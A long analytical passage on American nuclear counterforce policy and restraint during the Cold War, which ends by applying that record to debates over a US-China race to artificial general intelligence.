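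Three years later Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, reported that most of the available options were still "massive in both direct and collateral damage". Carter's first guidance, PD-18, accepted rough equality with the Soviet Union and rejected a disarming first strike. But a Pentagon study in 1978 concluded that Soviet leaders had a concept of victory in nuclear war. The study argued that the United States should deter them by threatening what they would need to win, such as their armies, weapons and command posts.

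This was the central idea of PD-59, which Carter signed on 25 July 1980. *Presidential Directive/NSC-59* (Carter, 1980) called it an "evolving countervailing strategy". If deterrence failed, the United States had to be able to fight well enough to deny the Soviets their war aims. It would first strike mainly "military and control targets", including armies on the move, and keep missile submarines in reserve.

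William Odom, the White House officer who drafted much of PD-59, wanted satellites and other sensors to find new targets during the war, so that commanders could strike, search again and strike again. He expected leaders to ration their remaining weapons and spend "days and weeks" looking for targets. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, doubted that a nuclear war would stay limited. Yet the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) recounts that he had practiced Odom's method in an exercise, tracking troops in Eastern Europe and Korea and targeting them with long-range nuclear weapons. Brown also insisted on an option to launch vulnerable ICBMs on warning of an attack. Odom and a colleague thought this "operationally a very dangerous thing", but the option stayed in the directive.

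Carter's advisers disagreed about what deterred Moscow. At a meeting in April 1979, Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought it was the threat to the Soviet population, but Brown disagreed. Politics also affected the timing. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, the White House memorandum recommending that Carter sign, mentioned sharp criticism that the administration was not dealing adequately with growing Soviet forces. Odom noted that the Republican platform in the summer of 1980 contained a lot of nuclear war-fighting doctrine.

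Edmund Muskie, who had replaced Vance, learned that the directive existed when newspapers revealed it in August. His adviser on Soviet affairs, Marshall Shulman, thought officials were giving too much weight to Soviet military writing. He pointed out that a Soviet analyst who read American military journals could easily conclude that Washington believed in victory too. He also warned that targeting leaders and command posts would make the Soviets feel more vulnerable and the balance less stable. Later evidence supports him on Soviet beliefs. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes a 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study which found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first.

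In October 1981 Reagan replaced PD-59 with NSDD-13, which kept most of its substance but used stronger language. It called for the ability to deny Moscow "a military victory at any level of conflict", and for command systems that could direct a long nuclear war. The United States would not rely on launching its ICBMs on warning, but would keep Soviet planners unsure whether it might. In a broader 1982 strategy statement, Reagan's officials wrote that if war came, the United States intended "to control escalation and to prevail".

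### What the planners in Omaha produced

None of the three presidents got the war plan he asked for. Officers in Omaha wrote it with very little civilian supervision, and the version that took effect in 1976 left out the limited strikes that Nixon had ordered. The options that supposedly spared Soviet cities would have destroyed them anyway because of how the planners had defined a city. Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official, discovered this in the 1980s after his staff gained access to the targeting data. With the support of Reagan's defense secretary, Miller and his staff then wrote guidance for truly limited strikes and for an option that would actually spare cities.

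In Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable* on Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), the political scientist Scott Sagan uses this episode to argue that Green overstates how much control civilians had over targeting. Green replies that the civilians wanted more refined ways to fight a nuclear war, while the officers stuck to a single huge attack that looked much more like mutual destruction. Both points are fair, and together they make the directives better evidence of what presidents wanted than of what would have happened, since a president who ordered a limited strike in 1980 might well have launched an enormous one.

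### Trident II and Pershing II

Demand for better weapons came partly from how Americans measured the nuclear balance. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes a mid-1970s argument that the Soviets would have more missile payload left after a nuclear exchange. American intelligence agencies soon adopted such measures, and the argument grew into the fear that Soviet missiles could destroy American silos.

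In 1970 Congress had refused to pay for a more accurate Poseidon, but the Navy's Trident II later gave submarines roughly the accuracy of the MX. The table applies the formula for kill probability to a silo that had a 70 per cent chance of surviving a Minuteman III warhead in 1972. The yields and miss distances are public estimates.

| Warhead | Yield | Half land within | Chance of destroying the silo |
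|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III in 1972 | 170 kilotons | 970 feet | 30% |
| Trident I | 100 kilotons | 1,250 feet | 14% |
| Trident II, smaller warhead | 100 kilotons | 400 feet | 77% |
| Trident II, larger warhead | 475 kilotons | 400 feet | 98% |

Accuracy accounts for most of the improvement. This mattered because most Trident IIs had to carry the smaller warhead. The government made only about 400 of the larger ones before it stopped production at the plant that built their plutonium cores.

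Schelling distinguished weapons that make a crisis safer from weapons that make it more dangerous, and Trident II did both. Because the Soviets could not find the submarines that carried it, their crews never had to fire early. But the missile gave Soviet commanders a strong reason to fire their own missiles early. It also heavily favoured the United States, since the Soviets kept most of their warheads on ICBMs and the United States did not.

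Pershing II was a smaller weapon with a shorter range, but it alarmed Moscow at least as much. The United States began placing 108 of them in West Germany in late 1983. Each carried one warhead with a radar that compared the ground below with a stored map, and half of the warheads would land within about 100 feet of the target. They could reach the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes. The force was far too small to disarm the Soviet Union, but it was well suited to attacking the command posts that PD-59 and NSDD-13 had made targets. American officials said Moscow was out of range, but Soviet leaders did not believe them. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated the Pershing IIs and the Soviet SS-20s they were deployed to counter.

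### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Unlike missiles in silos, which are protected by concrete, those on submarines and trucks survive mainly by being hard to find. An attacker may need 25 or more warheads to cover everywhere a mobile launcher could have driven, but only one if the attacker knows where the launcher will be when the warhead arrives. Intelligence can therefore threaten a hidden force more than thousands of extra warheads can.

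Schelling had suggested that the Navy should look for ways to find submarines and hope to fail, but to a considerable extent the Navy succeeded in finding them. Microphones on the seabed and towed behind ships picked up the noise of Soviet submarines, and from 1972 a worldwide network of intelligence centres combined these recordings with intercepted radio signals and other reports.

The Navy also discovered that it had misunderstood Soviet naval plans. American admirals had long expected the Soviet fleet to attack convoys in the Atlantic, as German submarines had done. In the 1970s, analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research institute, argued from Soviet writings and exercises that the fleet would instead stay close to home and guard its missile submarines in protected waters called bastions. Secret intelligence confirmed this around 1980. Most of it came from intercepted signals,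 but Ford and Rosenberg (2005), in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, report that some came from people with access to senior Soviet leaders.

The Navy exploited this discovery in its Maritime Strategy. In a conventional war, American submarines would enter the bastions and sink Soviet missile submarines while carriers threatened the Soviet coast. Moscow would have to keep most of its navy at home, so fewer Soviet submarines could attack convoys, and the nuclear balance would shift towards the United States before either side had used a nuclear weapon. The Navy practised by sending groups of attack submarines towards Soviet waters, and reportedly staged mock sinkings under the polar ice.

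Critics feared that Soviet leaders would fire their submarine missiles rather than lose them. The Navy believed that making Soviet defeat look certain would deter war altogether. Admiral William Small, who oversaw much of the planning, later said of the danger of escalation that "no one knew or should have tried to really know". Some observers doubted that a president would have let the Navy attack missile submarines, and Ford and Rosenberg allow that the strategy may have been a bluff. But it could influence Soviet planners only if they took it seriously, and then they also had to consider firing early.

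Sagan argues that pressure on Soviet submarines near the American coast had the unintended benefit of pushing them back towards home waters, which gave American bombers more warning of an attack. Green accepts the principle but points out that the older submarines that threatened the bombers never stopped patrolling.

Mobile missiles were harder to follow because they made little noise and could hide among ordinary traffic. Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) describes how the United States used satellites, intercepted signals and other sources to map where the missiles operated. Its main claim is that U.S. intelligence was much better than most experts believed. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises the research but notes how often the article uses words such as "likely", "suggestive" and "could have" when describing what the United States could do.

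### How secure the stalemate was

The records show that American counterforce was serious, but not that an attack would have worked. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that a pre-emptive attack would severely damage only 42 per cent of Soviet long-range forces. The United States could have done much better against silos and submarines in the 1980s, but by then the Soviet Union had roughly 10,000 long-range warheads, so an attack that destroyed 95 per cent of them would still have left about 500.

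Colin Gray and Keith Payne thought the United States should plan to win even this kind of war. *Victory Is Possible* (1980), published in the summer that Carter signed PD-59, argued that the threat to destroy Soviet society left a president with no sensible option if deterrence failed. Gray and Payne wanted to attack the Soviet state's means of political control and to combine counterforce with civil and missile defences, which they thought might hold American deaths to about 20 million. They reasoned that a president who expected the country to survive could more credibly promise to fight for Europe. The casualty estimate was the weak point, since it depended on defences that nobody had built and on the Soviets not responding to them.

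In 2006, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States could disarm Russia or would soon be able to, and they acknowledged that a frightened Russia might act rashly. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), they argued that stalemate is hard to achieve and easy to lose, so governments have good reasons to keep competing.

Green reached a similar conclusion after reading about 20,000 pages of archival documents for a study of the years 1969 to 1979. He found that civilian leaders in three administrations chose to compete, with little sign that the armed services or arms manufacturers had forced them to. The leaders worried about whether American forces would survive, and about shelters that might allow Soviet leaders to live through a war. They also preferred to compete in technology, where the United States was ahead. In *Roundtable XXIII-11*, a second discussion of the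 book, Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) give the example of Schlesinger telling the British defence minister that he liked cruise missiles partly because they would "increase the problems of verification".

Robert Jervis, the best-known critic of counterforce, thought this competition was largely irrelevant. He wrote that mutual assured destruction "is a fact, not a policy". If each side can destroy the other after absorbing an attack, neither can change that by writing a directive or believing in victory. Charles Glaser, who also defends this view, thinks Green makes the balance look more delicate than it was and underestimates the influence of the armed services. But he admits that steady civilian support for counterforce remains a puzzle.

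Green agrees with Jervis that the United States never escaped the stalemate, but thinks it came close and gained other benefits by trying, including reassured allies and a Soviet Union that spent more on defending itself. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne 2017) found in American and Soviet records that neither government ever settled on the idea that mutual vulnerability would last. Green and Milne therefore explain better than Jervis what governments believed and which weapons they bought, but Jervis is better on what they could have done with those weapons.

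Jasen Castillo, who reviewed Green's book alongside Sagan, raises a more worrying possibility. If the United States could have saved many of its people by striking first but would still have suffered terribly, it would have had a reason to attack in a desperate crisis even though it could not expect a tolerable war. In Schelling's game, that raises the value of surprise while leaving war a disaster. Sagan therefore thinks historians should spend less time asking whether officials believed in mutual destruction and more asking whether counterforce made a mistaken attack more likely. False warnings and near misses are the best evidence on that question, but they are hard to interpret because none led to war.

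### Whether a government that builds for both purposes has shown restraint

Presidents who signed plans to prevail in a nuclear war did not act as if they expected to win one. Kennedy had a large nuclear advantage in October 1962 and still traded away the Jupiter missiles. In January 1984 Reagan told the Soviet people that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In September 1986, a few weeks before he and Gorbachev discussed deep nuclear cuts in Reykjavik, his staff produced another secret strategy that called for the ability to prevail. These positions can be consistent, since a government can plan for the failure of deterrence while being determined to prevent it. But Soviet planners could see the accurate American missiles without knowing what a president would do in a crisis.

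The earlier refusals still count as restraint, as this history defines it, even though counterforce work continued. McNamara could have bought 2,300 Minutemen and Packard could have let the Mark 19 go ahead, whatever the planners in Omaha were doing. But the counterforce record makes officials' stated reasons less convincing. In *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the historian James Cameron shows that officials who wanted to preserve American advantages began to talk about stability only in the 1970s, when Soviet MIRVs threatened American silos. Brown even defended the MX as "conducive to stability", partly because it would force the Soviets to spend money on protecting their own missiles.

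Cameron sees the first START treaty as the success of this approach, because it cut the heavy Soviet missiles that worried Washington and left accurate American weapons such as Trident II relatively unrestricted. The treaty did favour the United States, but it also removed half of the missiles most dangerous to American silos, which reduced one reason for launching early. An agreement can favour one side and still make a crisis safer, so evidence of advantage does not prove that officials were insincere about stability.

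Some of the restraint on counterforce was also short-lived. The United States refused to build land-based weapons for attacking silos for about five years, until Schlesinger's accuracy programme of 1974. It went without submarine-based ones for two decades, mostly because the technology took that long to develop. It never paused its tracking of Soviet submarines. The tracking was secret, so Congress could not debate it as it had debated Poseidon, and no arms control treaty limited it.

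### What allies needed

Defenders of counterforce answer that the United States had no choice, because it had promised to protect countries it could not easily defend with conventional forces. In its secret strategy of 1982, the U.S. government admitted that the nuclear umbrella over its allies had "eroded" and that it might become less willing to use nuclear weapons first. Paul Nitze thought attacking Soviet cities would be suicidal, and that only an ability to defeat Soviet forces would make the promise to protect allies believable. Castillo suspects the arms race would have been much less intense if the United States had not had to protect Europe, or had tried to do so with conventional forces.

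Allied pressure did not always lead to counterforce. Carter's officials at first thought that NATO already had enough weapons to offset the SS-20, and it was largely West Germany that persuaded them otherwise. The West Germans wanted a visible American commitment, which did not depend on Pershing II's ability to hit Soviet command posts. Concepts of nuclear war-fighting made Europeans nervous. When Brzezinski wanted public credit for PD-59 as a major change of strategy, the State Department's Reginald Bartholomew warned that there would be "hell to pay with our allies".

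Besides counterforce, the American guarantee also relied on several hundred thousand American troops in Europe and on the British and French nuclear forces. Schelling's threat of a war that might slip out of control did not require the ability to disarm the Soviet Union. The promise to allies therefore explains why successive governments wanted some nuclear options short of destroying cities, but it does not show that they needed to threaten most of the Soviet force.

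### The argument over superiority in 2026

The same dispute has returned because the United States now faces two large nuclear rivals. A bipartisan congressional commission concluded in 2023 that the country needed nuclear forces larger in size, different in composition, or both. Matthew Kroenig, a member of that commission, had argued in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) that nuclear superiority helps a country prevail in a crisis.

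Kroenig argues that the side that would lose less in a nuclear war will run a greater risk of one in a crisis. Suppose a government values what is at stake as highly as one million of its citizens' lives, and a nuclear war would kill 100 million of them. If it weighs only the expected deaths against the stakes, it should accept up to a 1 per cent risk of war to get its way. If better weapons and defences would cut the deaths to 20 million, it should accept up to 5 per cent. An opponent that cares equally about the outcome but still expects 100 million deaths should back down first.

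In a Stimson Center paper, *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) reply that leaders in real crises did not think this way. In their view, a force that can survive an attack and retaliate is enough to deter one, and anything beyond that looks like preparation for a first strike. They cite research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that countries with nuclear weapons succeeded in 16 per cent of their attempts to coerce opponents without them, compared with 33 per cent for countries without nuclear weapons. The comparison is suggestive, but nuclear powers may have succeeded less often because they made harder demands.

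Preble and Ruiz also say Kroenig contradicts himself by favouring attacks on weapons but measuring the harm of war in deaths. This objection is weak, since destroying an enemy's weapons is one way to prevent deaths. The more serious problem is that no president could tell a 1 per cent risk of war from a 5 per cent risk, and an opponent fighting close to home may care far more about the outcome and so might accept the greater risk even with the weaker force.

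Supporters of superiority see that last problem as a reason to want more superiority. Green argues that America's rivals will usually care more than the United States does about disputes in their own regions, including the one over Taiwan, and that Washington relies on military superiority to compensate. He thinks that if Washington wants to avoid a new arms race, it will probably have to give up some of its commitments. Preble and Ruiz discuss only how to deter a nuclear attack on the United States itself, so they do not answer his point about regional disputes.

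The Trump administration has not fully set out its own position. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief and a co-editor of the 2013 volume *Strategic Stability*, told the Senate in March 2026 that the administration did not intend to conduct a nuclear posture review.

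## What the episodes share and where they differ

Six American decisions between the 1950s and 2014 count as restraint or come close to it.

| What the United States passed up | Who decided | Main reasons at the time | Did the limit bind Moscow? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive war and a much larger first missile force (1955-60) | Eisenhower | Fear for the economy and for free government at home | No | Permanently for preventive war; until Kennedy for missile numbers |
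| More than 1,000 Minuteman missiles (1961-65) | McNamara, under Kennedy and Johnson | Little gain from extra missiles, no hope of a clean first strike, risk of an arms race | No, until the 1972 freeze on launchers | The number never rose again, but warheads multiplied from 1970 |
| A nationwide missile defence (1966-72) | McNamara and Johnson, then Nixon | Expected Soviet response, doubtful performance, cost | Yes, from 1972 | 30 years under the treaty |
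| Warheads designed to destroy silos (1969-71) | Packard, Laird and Congress | Arms talks, fear of prompting a Soviet first strike | No | Three to five years |
| More than 50 MX missiles in silos (1985) | Congress | Silos too easy to destroy | No | Until the last MX retired in 2005 |
| Several warheads on each land-based missile (1991-2014) | George H. W. Bush, then Obama | Crisis stability, lower warhead limits | No, because START II never took effect | Still in place in late 2026 |

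The table omits MIRVs in the 1970s because the United States went ahead with them, which makes them a useful comparison. Of the episodes in the table, only the limit on missile defence bound the Soviet Union on equal terms from the start. But American restraint sometimes lasted without a matching Soviet promise. The United States kept to 1,000 Minutemen after the Soviets had built more missiles, and it still puts one warhead on each ICBM although Russia does not.

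### Choice or necessity

Karl Mueller, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that mutual vulnerability came "far more" from the laws of physics, which make missile defence difficult, than from any American enthusiasm for being vulnerable. He is right about why Americans stayed vulnerable. A defence that stopped 95 per cent of 1,000 warheads would still have let 50 through, which could have destroyed most large American cities. But the difficulty of defence doesn't explain why the American government turned down weapons that worked. For each decision, one can ask whether a government indifferent to stability would have done the same because the weapon was too expensive or likely to fail.

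Missile defence fits Mueller's remark best, since the technical doubts alone were reason enough to wait. But such doubts don't give a government a reason to promise never to build a weapon, so the ABM Treaty was partly a result of bargaining too.

Minuteman worked, and at McNamara's planned rate of more than 60 missiles a month, American factories would have needed less than two years to build the other 1,300 the Air Force wanted. Cost would probably have stopped the programme well short of that number, since the budget director wanted even fewer missiles than McNamara did.

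Cost and stability also often favoured the same weapons. In his 1966 memorandum to Johnson, McNamara compared the ten-year cost of each thousand pounds of missile payload that would survive a Soviet attack. After a light attack, Minuteman cost $6.9 million and Polaris $31.8 million. After a heavy one, Minuteman's cost rose to $62 million, while Polaris's stayed the same because the Soviets could not find the submarines. A government that expected a heavy attack would therefore have preferred submarines to more silos on cost alone.

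Accurate warheads are the clearest case in which the United States held back by choice. It later built them, so they were feasible, and the early steps were cheap. Neither cost nor technical failure explains why the Pentagon itself argued against extra money for them in 1971. It did so partly to protect the arms talks, but those talks were themselves an attempt to limit the arms race.

The cap on MX is harder to judge. Each MX warhead was much cheaper than one on the small missile that Congress was also paying to develop, which favoured buying more MX missiles. But a government that thought only about fighting a war would also have hesitated to put its best missile where the enemy could easily destroy it. As for land-based MIRVs, the end of the Cold War and the treaty limits would have reduced the number of warheads anyway. Concern for stability helps explain why the cuts fell on missiles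 in silos, though keeping warheads on submarines was also in the American interest.

Eisenhower's rejection of preventive war was a choice, because his advisers later judged that a surprise attack could have succeeded. His reasons had little to do with the theory of stability, which Schelling had not yet published.

Physics and cost therefore explain much of the record, but not all of it. Fear of the Soviet reaction mattered most in the decision on accurate warheads, which was also where American restraint lasted the shortest time.

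### What the Soviet Union built

In 1966 McNamara projected that the Soviet Union would have between 660 and 1,000 ICBMs by 1971. It had 1,308, not counting older types, according to the Soviet records in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. The Soviet force passed the American total of 1,054 in 1970 and reached 1,416 in 1976.

Albert Wohlstetter, who had led the study of bomber bases in the 1950s, thought this kind of error was typical. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter 1974), he tested the common belief that the Pentagon always exaggerated the Soviet threat and then built weapons to match. He took 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers from the defence secretaries' annual statements between 1962 and 1972 and compared them with what the Soviets later deployed.

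The midpoint of the forecast was too high in only two of the 51 cases, and even the top of the range reached the actual number in only nine. For ICBMs, the midpoint averaged 67 per cent of the actual force. Since many of those missiles already existed when officials made the forecasts, Wohlstetter also compared predicted growth with actual growth. The Soviet ICBM force grew about three times as much as the midpoint forecasts predicted. He thought Americans had assumed that Moscow shared their idea of how much was enough. As late as 1965, McNamara said he saw no sign that the Soviets wanted a force as large as the American one.

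The New York Review of Books objected that Soviet forces had rarely exceeded the government's worst-case estimates, and that government experts had usually overstated the danger. The two sides were partly discussing different years and different things. Wohlstetter's sample began just after the missile gap, when Americans had badly overestimated Soviet ICBMs. He answered that they had underestimated Soviet medium-range missiles by roughly as much in the same period. His sample also ended before the mid-1970s, when Americans began to overestimate Soviet forces. According to Podvig, American intelligence predicted in 1981 and 1982 that the Soviets would have about 10,000 ICBM warheads by 1988, while Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500. Wohlstetter was right about the number of launchers in the 1960s, but his finding does not show that Americans generally underestimated Soviet power.

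He also questioned the idea that each side automatically responds to the other's weapons by building more of its own. A government that expects a very large threat may decide that a response is futile, which in his view was McNamara's main argument against a heavy missile defence. Restraint could also encourage the other side to build, because a government may see a chance to get ahead if it expects its rival not to expand its forces.

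Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, seemed to think something like this had happened. *Engineer Memoirs*, an Army oral history, quotes him as saying, "When we built, they built. When we cut, they built even more." The remark is second-hand, but the Soviets did keep building after the Americans stopped at 1,000 Minutemen.

The timing makes it unlikely that American restraint caused the Soviet build-up. Milne traces the build-up to a defence plan that Khrushchev's successors adopted in 1965 to end the inferiority that the Cuban missile crisis had exposed. McNamara had only just given up his goal of 1,200 Minutemen. In 1966 the United States had 1,446 long-range missiles on land and at sea, and McNamara estimated that the Soviet Union had between 431 and 500. Stopping with a lead of about three to one would not have looked like much of a concession to Soviet leaders.

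The United States also did not cut its striking power. Kitchen (1966) noted that McNamara planned to hold the number of missiles steady while raising the number of warheads on them from about 1,400 to more than 4,000 by 1972. The Soviets therefore never had the chance to respond to a halt in every important part of the American buildup.

### How American restraint looked from Moscow

The best direct evidence of Soviet thinking comes from the interviews with former officers, weapons designers and officials in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), a study for the Pentagon. According to the National Security Archive, nearly all of the Soviet participants said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. They had wanted more ICBMs than the Americans because they thought Washington was determined to stay ahead.

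McNamara had chosen silos partly because they could survive an attack, but Soviet officers concluded from satellite pictures that the missiles inside must be for striking first. The silos seemed poorly protected and stood close to one another and to their control centres.

Soviet analysts also worried about weapons the United States had not built. Sergei Blagovolin, a researcher at a Moscow institute, told Hines and colleagues that in about 1971 he had worked on a study of American industry, which estimated that the United States could produce 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year within a few months of mobilizing. Officials used the estimate to justify Soviet military programmes. No American limit on Minuteman could have eased this fear, because it was about what American factories might produce.

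Many interviewees blamed the Soviet arms industry for the size of the build-up. They said it delivered more weapons than the armed forces had requested and resisted cuts to protect jobs. Milne cites a count of at least 11 types of Soviet ICBM in 20 versions, against four American types in six versions. If factories and design bureaus determined how many weapons were built, American restraint could have had little effect on that number.

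This evidence calls for some caution. The interviewers worked from a mix of tapes, notes and memory, and some of the Soviets were uneasy about the questions. Former officers also had an obvious interest in blaming industrialists. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely convinced that industry had set the size of the force.

Historians also disagree about what the Soviet build-up was for. Podvig argues that the Soviets mainly wanted to be able to retaliate. They strengthened silos and developed mobile missiles. In the late 1970s, they abandoned a guided warhead that would have made their missiles much more accurate. Milne thinks most Soviet leaders still hoped to escape mutual vulnerability. She describes an exercise in about 1972 in which Brezhnev was told that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, and turned pale when asked to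 press a launch button. Afterwards, officials altered their computer models to make nuclear war look less destructive.

Podvig has better evidence of what the weapons could do because he uses technical records from the time. Milne relies heavily on the same interviews as Hines and colleagues, but she better explains why frightened leaders kept approving more missiles. In both accounts, knowing that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe did not lead Moscow to limit its forces.

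The Soviets did not copy the American limit on missile numbers. They accepted a limit on missile defence, but only as part of a treaty that bound both sides. They also deployed a mobile missile with one warhead, the kind of weapon that the Scowcroft Commission wanted and the United States cancelled. By 1990 they had 288 of these missiles, called Topol. But they had begun developing Topol in 1977, six years before the commission reported, so they were not following an American example.

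### Whether restraint made the United States less safe

A rival may gain nothing by refusing to match a country's restraint. The Soviet build-up made the United States less safe only if it gave the Soviet Union an advantage it could use in a war or a crisis.

In 1981 American intelligence estimated that Soviet ICBMs could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman force by aiming two warheads at each silo. Podvig calculates that the Soviets barely reached that level in 1991. American analysts thought half the warheads on the improved Soviet missiles would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets, while Soviet planners put the distance at 350 to 400 metres. Missiles as accurate as the Americans feared did not enter service until 1988.

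The limit of 1,000 did make the Soviets' task easier. By 1979 their MIRVed ICBMs carried more than 3,000 warheads, enough to aim two at every Minuteman silo but not at each of the 2,300 silos the Air Force had wanted. But the Soviets could have added more warheads, and American submarines would have survived either way. Kitchen reported an estimate that 2,340 missile warheads and 830 bomber weapons would survive a Soviet surprise attack in 1972 and could be used in reply. The Soviets built more ICBMs than that estimate assumed, but the extra missiles could not threaten submarines at sea.

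A larger Minuteman force would also have been a greater threat to Soviet missiles, since about 40 per cent of Soviet silos were still weakly protected in 1979. Soviet leaders who already suspected an American first strike would have had better grounds for their suspicion and more reason to fire early.

Some of the Soviet build-up may even have made Americans safer. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the Soviet General Staff, told Hines and colleagues that his country could not have retaliated massively against an American attack in 1962. It could do so only from the late 1960s, which in his view "provided some stability". McNamara had welcomed Soviet silos for the same reason.

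Restraint may still have done political harm. The belief that American silos were vulnerable shook confidence in the deterrent in the late 1970s, and by Podvig's account it helped bring about the MX, Trident II and the Strategic Defense Initiative. Allies and rivals react to what they believe about the balance, so even a mistaken fear can do harm. But this fear came from a mistake about the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which building another thousand Minuteman missiles would not have corrected.

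The Soviet build-up never gave Moscow the ability to disarm the United States. Nobody can say whether American restraint slowed that build-up, because that depends on how many missiles the Soviets would have built against a larger American force.

### When restraint was easiest

American governments found it easiest to hold back when more weapons would have achieved little. McNamara expected little from extra Minutemen or a large missile defence, and the limits on both lasted for decades. But better accuracy was expected to make missiles much more effective against silos, and the government stopped pursuing it only briefly.

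A secure second strike also helped by making mistakes less dangerous. In 1966 McNamara could decline to pay for mobile missiles, missile-carrying ships and interceptors around silos because he expected that American forces could retaliate even against the worst threat he considered. Without Polaris, underestimating the Soviet force by several hundred missiles might have been disastrous.

Restraint was also easier when each side could count the other's weapons. Wohlstetter found that American estimates of launchers already under construction were very good, on average 3 per cent too low for ICBMs and 2 per cent too high for submarine missiles. The large errors were in forecasts of what the Soviets would start building next. A Soviet ICBM launcher took about a year and a half to finish, and a new Minuteman took about 26 months from order to deployment. If Washington waited to order Minutemen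 until it saw construction begin, the Soviets would finish about eight months earlier, a delay that a country with submarines at sea could accept.

Finally, weapons were easier to stop before engineers had tested them and before military services, contractors and members of Congress had come to depend on them. That helps explain why Packard could postpone the Mark 19 warhead while MIRV went ahead, and why Congress capped the MX instead of cancelling it. Missile defence is a partial exception, because McNamara delayed it for a year despite its strong support from the Joint Chiefs and in Congress in 1966.

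Six decisions are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most. The United States had a secure second strike in every case after the early 1960s, including MIRV, which it deployed anyway. A secure second strike may therefore have been necessary for restraint, but it was not enough. The limits on Minuteman and missile defence both concerned weapons that offered little benefit and that the other side could count, so either condition might explain why the limits lasted. Accurate warheads and MIRVs differed in how far development had gone, in how many groups supported them, and in whether Washington could hold back without Soviet agreement.

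A better test case would be a weapon that promised a large advantage, that each side could watch the other develop, and that both governments had a real chance to give up early. Gerard Smith's 1969 proposal to stop MIRV testing came closest to creating such a case, but Nixon would not let him present it to the Soviets.

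## What AI strategists take from the nuclear record

American writers on competition with China disagree about what would happen if one country were first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Some look further ahead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Those who think the first country could keep its lead permanently tend to want the United States to win the race, or to make sure that nobody does. Those who expect a shorter or less useful lead put more weight on surviving whatever happens. All of them can find support in different parts of the nuclear record.

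### The case for winning

In July 2025 the White House published an AI action plan called *Winning the Race*. Officials described a contest for global dominance in AI and compared it to the space race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites the plan as an example of the pressure to stay ahead. The paper lists what the first country to reach AGI might gain, including influence over technical standards, access to new markets, leverage over other governments and military advantage.

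The space race is a low-stakes precedent, because the Soviet Union lost little more than prestige when Americans reached the Moon first. A stronger argument for trying to win is that a lead in AI could grow by itself. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written that because AI systems can help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has speculated about doing a decade's research in a year. If that became possible, a country that paused for a year could fall ten years of research behind a rival that carried on. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote both men in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* but do not conclude that anyone should try to win.

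Advocates of winning the AI race can also point to Matthew Kroenig's claim that nuclear superiority helps a country prevail in a crisis, and to Harold Brown's remark that the Soviets kept building when the Americans cut. The history of MIRV counts against them. The American lead lasted only a few years, and American silos were in more danger once the Soviets had MIRVs too. A lead in AI would have to last longer, or be more useful while it lasted, to turn out better.

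Several analysts doubt that it would. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone so close together that the leader could not reshape the international order. James Fearon argues in the same volume that even a much richer and better-armed country could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one, and that AGI would therefore give the United States only limited leverage over China. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) leaves the economic question open. It distinguishes early gains that fade from advantages that reinforce themselves.

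Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when neither government knows how close the other is, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but a government that believes it is competing for dominance has good reasons to hide its progress.

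Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call a race to superintelligence self-defeating and, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, concluded that it would threaten international stability even more than the nuclear race did. The more decisive the advantage from winning, the more reason the loser has to attack before the winner gains it. Merely believing that the advantage would be decisive may be enough to make governments act rashly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

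### When holding back is rational

Abraham and colleagues modeled this disagreement as a game between two countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, either to develop AGI carefully or to accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risks. One country always gets AGI first and receives a payoff *A*. The other uses the technology later and receives *B*, which is normally smaller. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country still has a chance *x* of being first, but *x* is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which represents dangers such as AI that escapes control, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

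Accelerating pays, whatever the other country does, if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating, before counting the danger. If being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 30 per cent chance of beating a faster one, the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the danger subtracts 10 from each country's payoff and when it subtracts 25.

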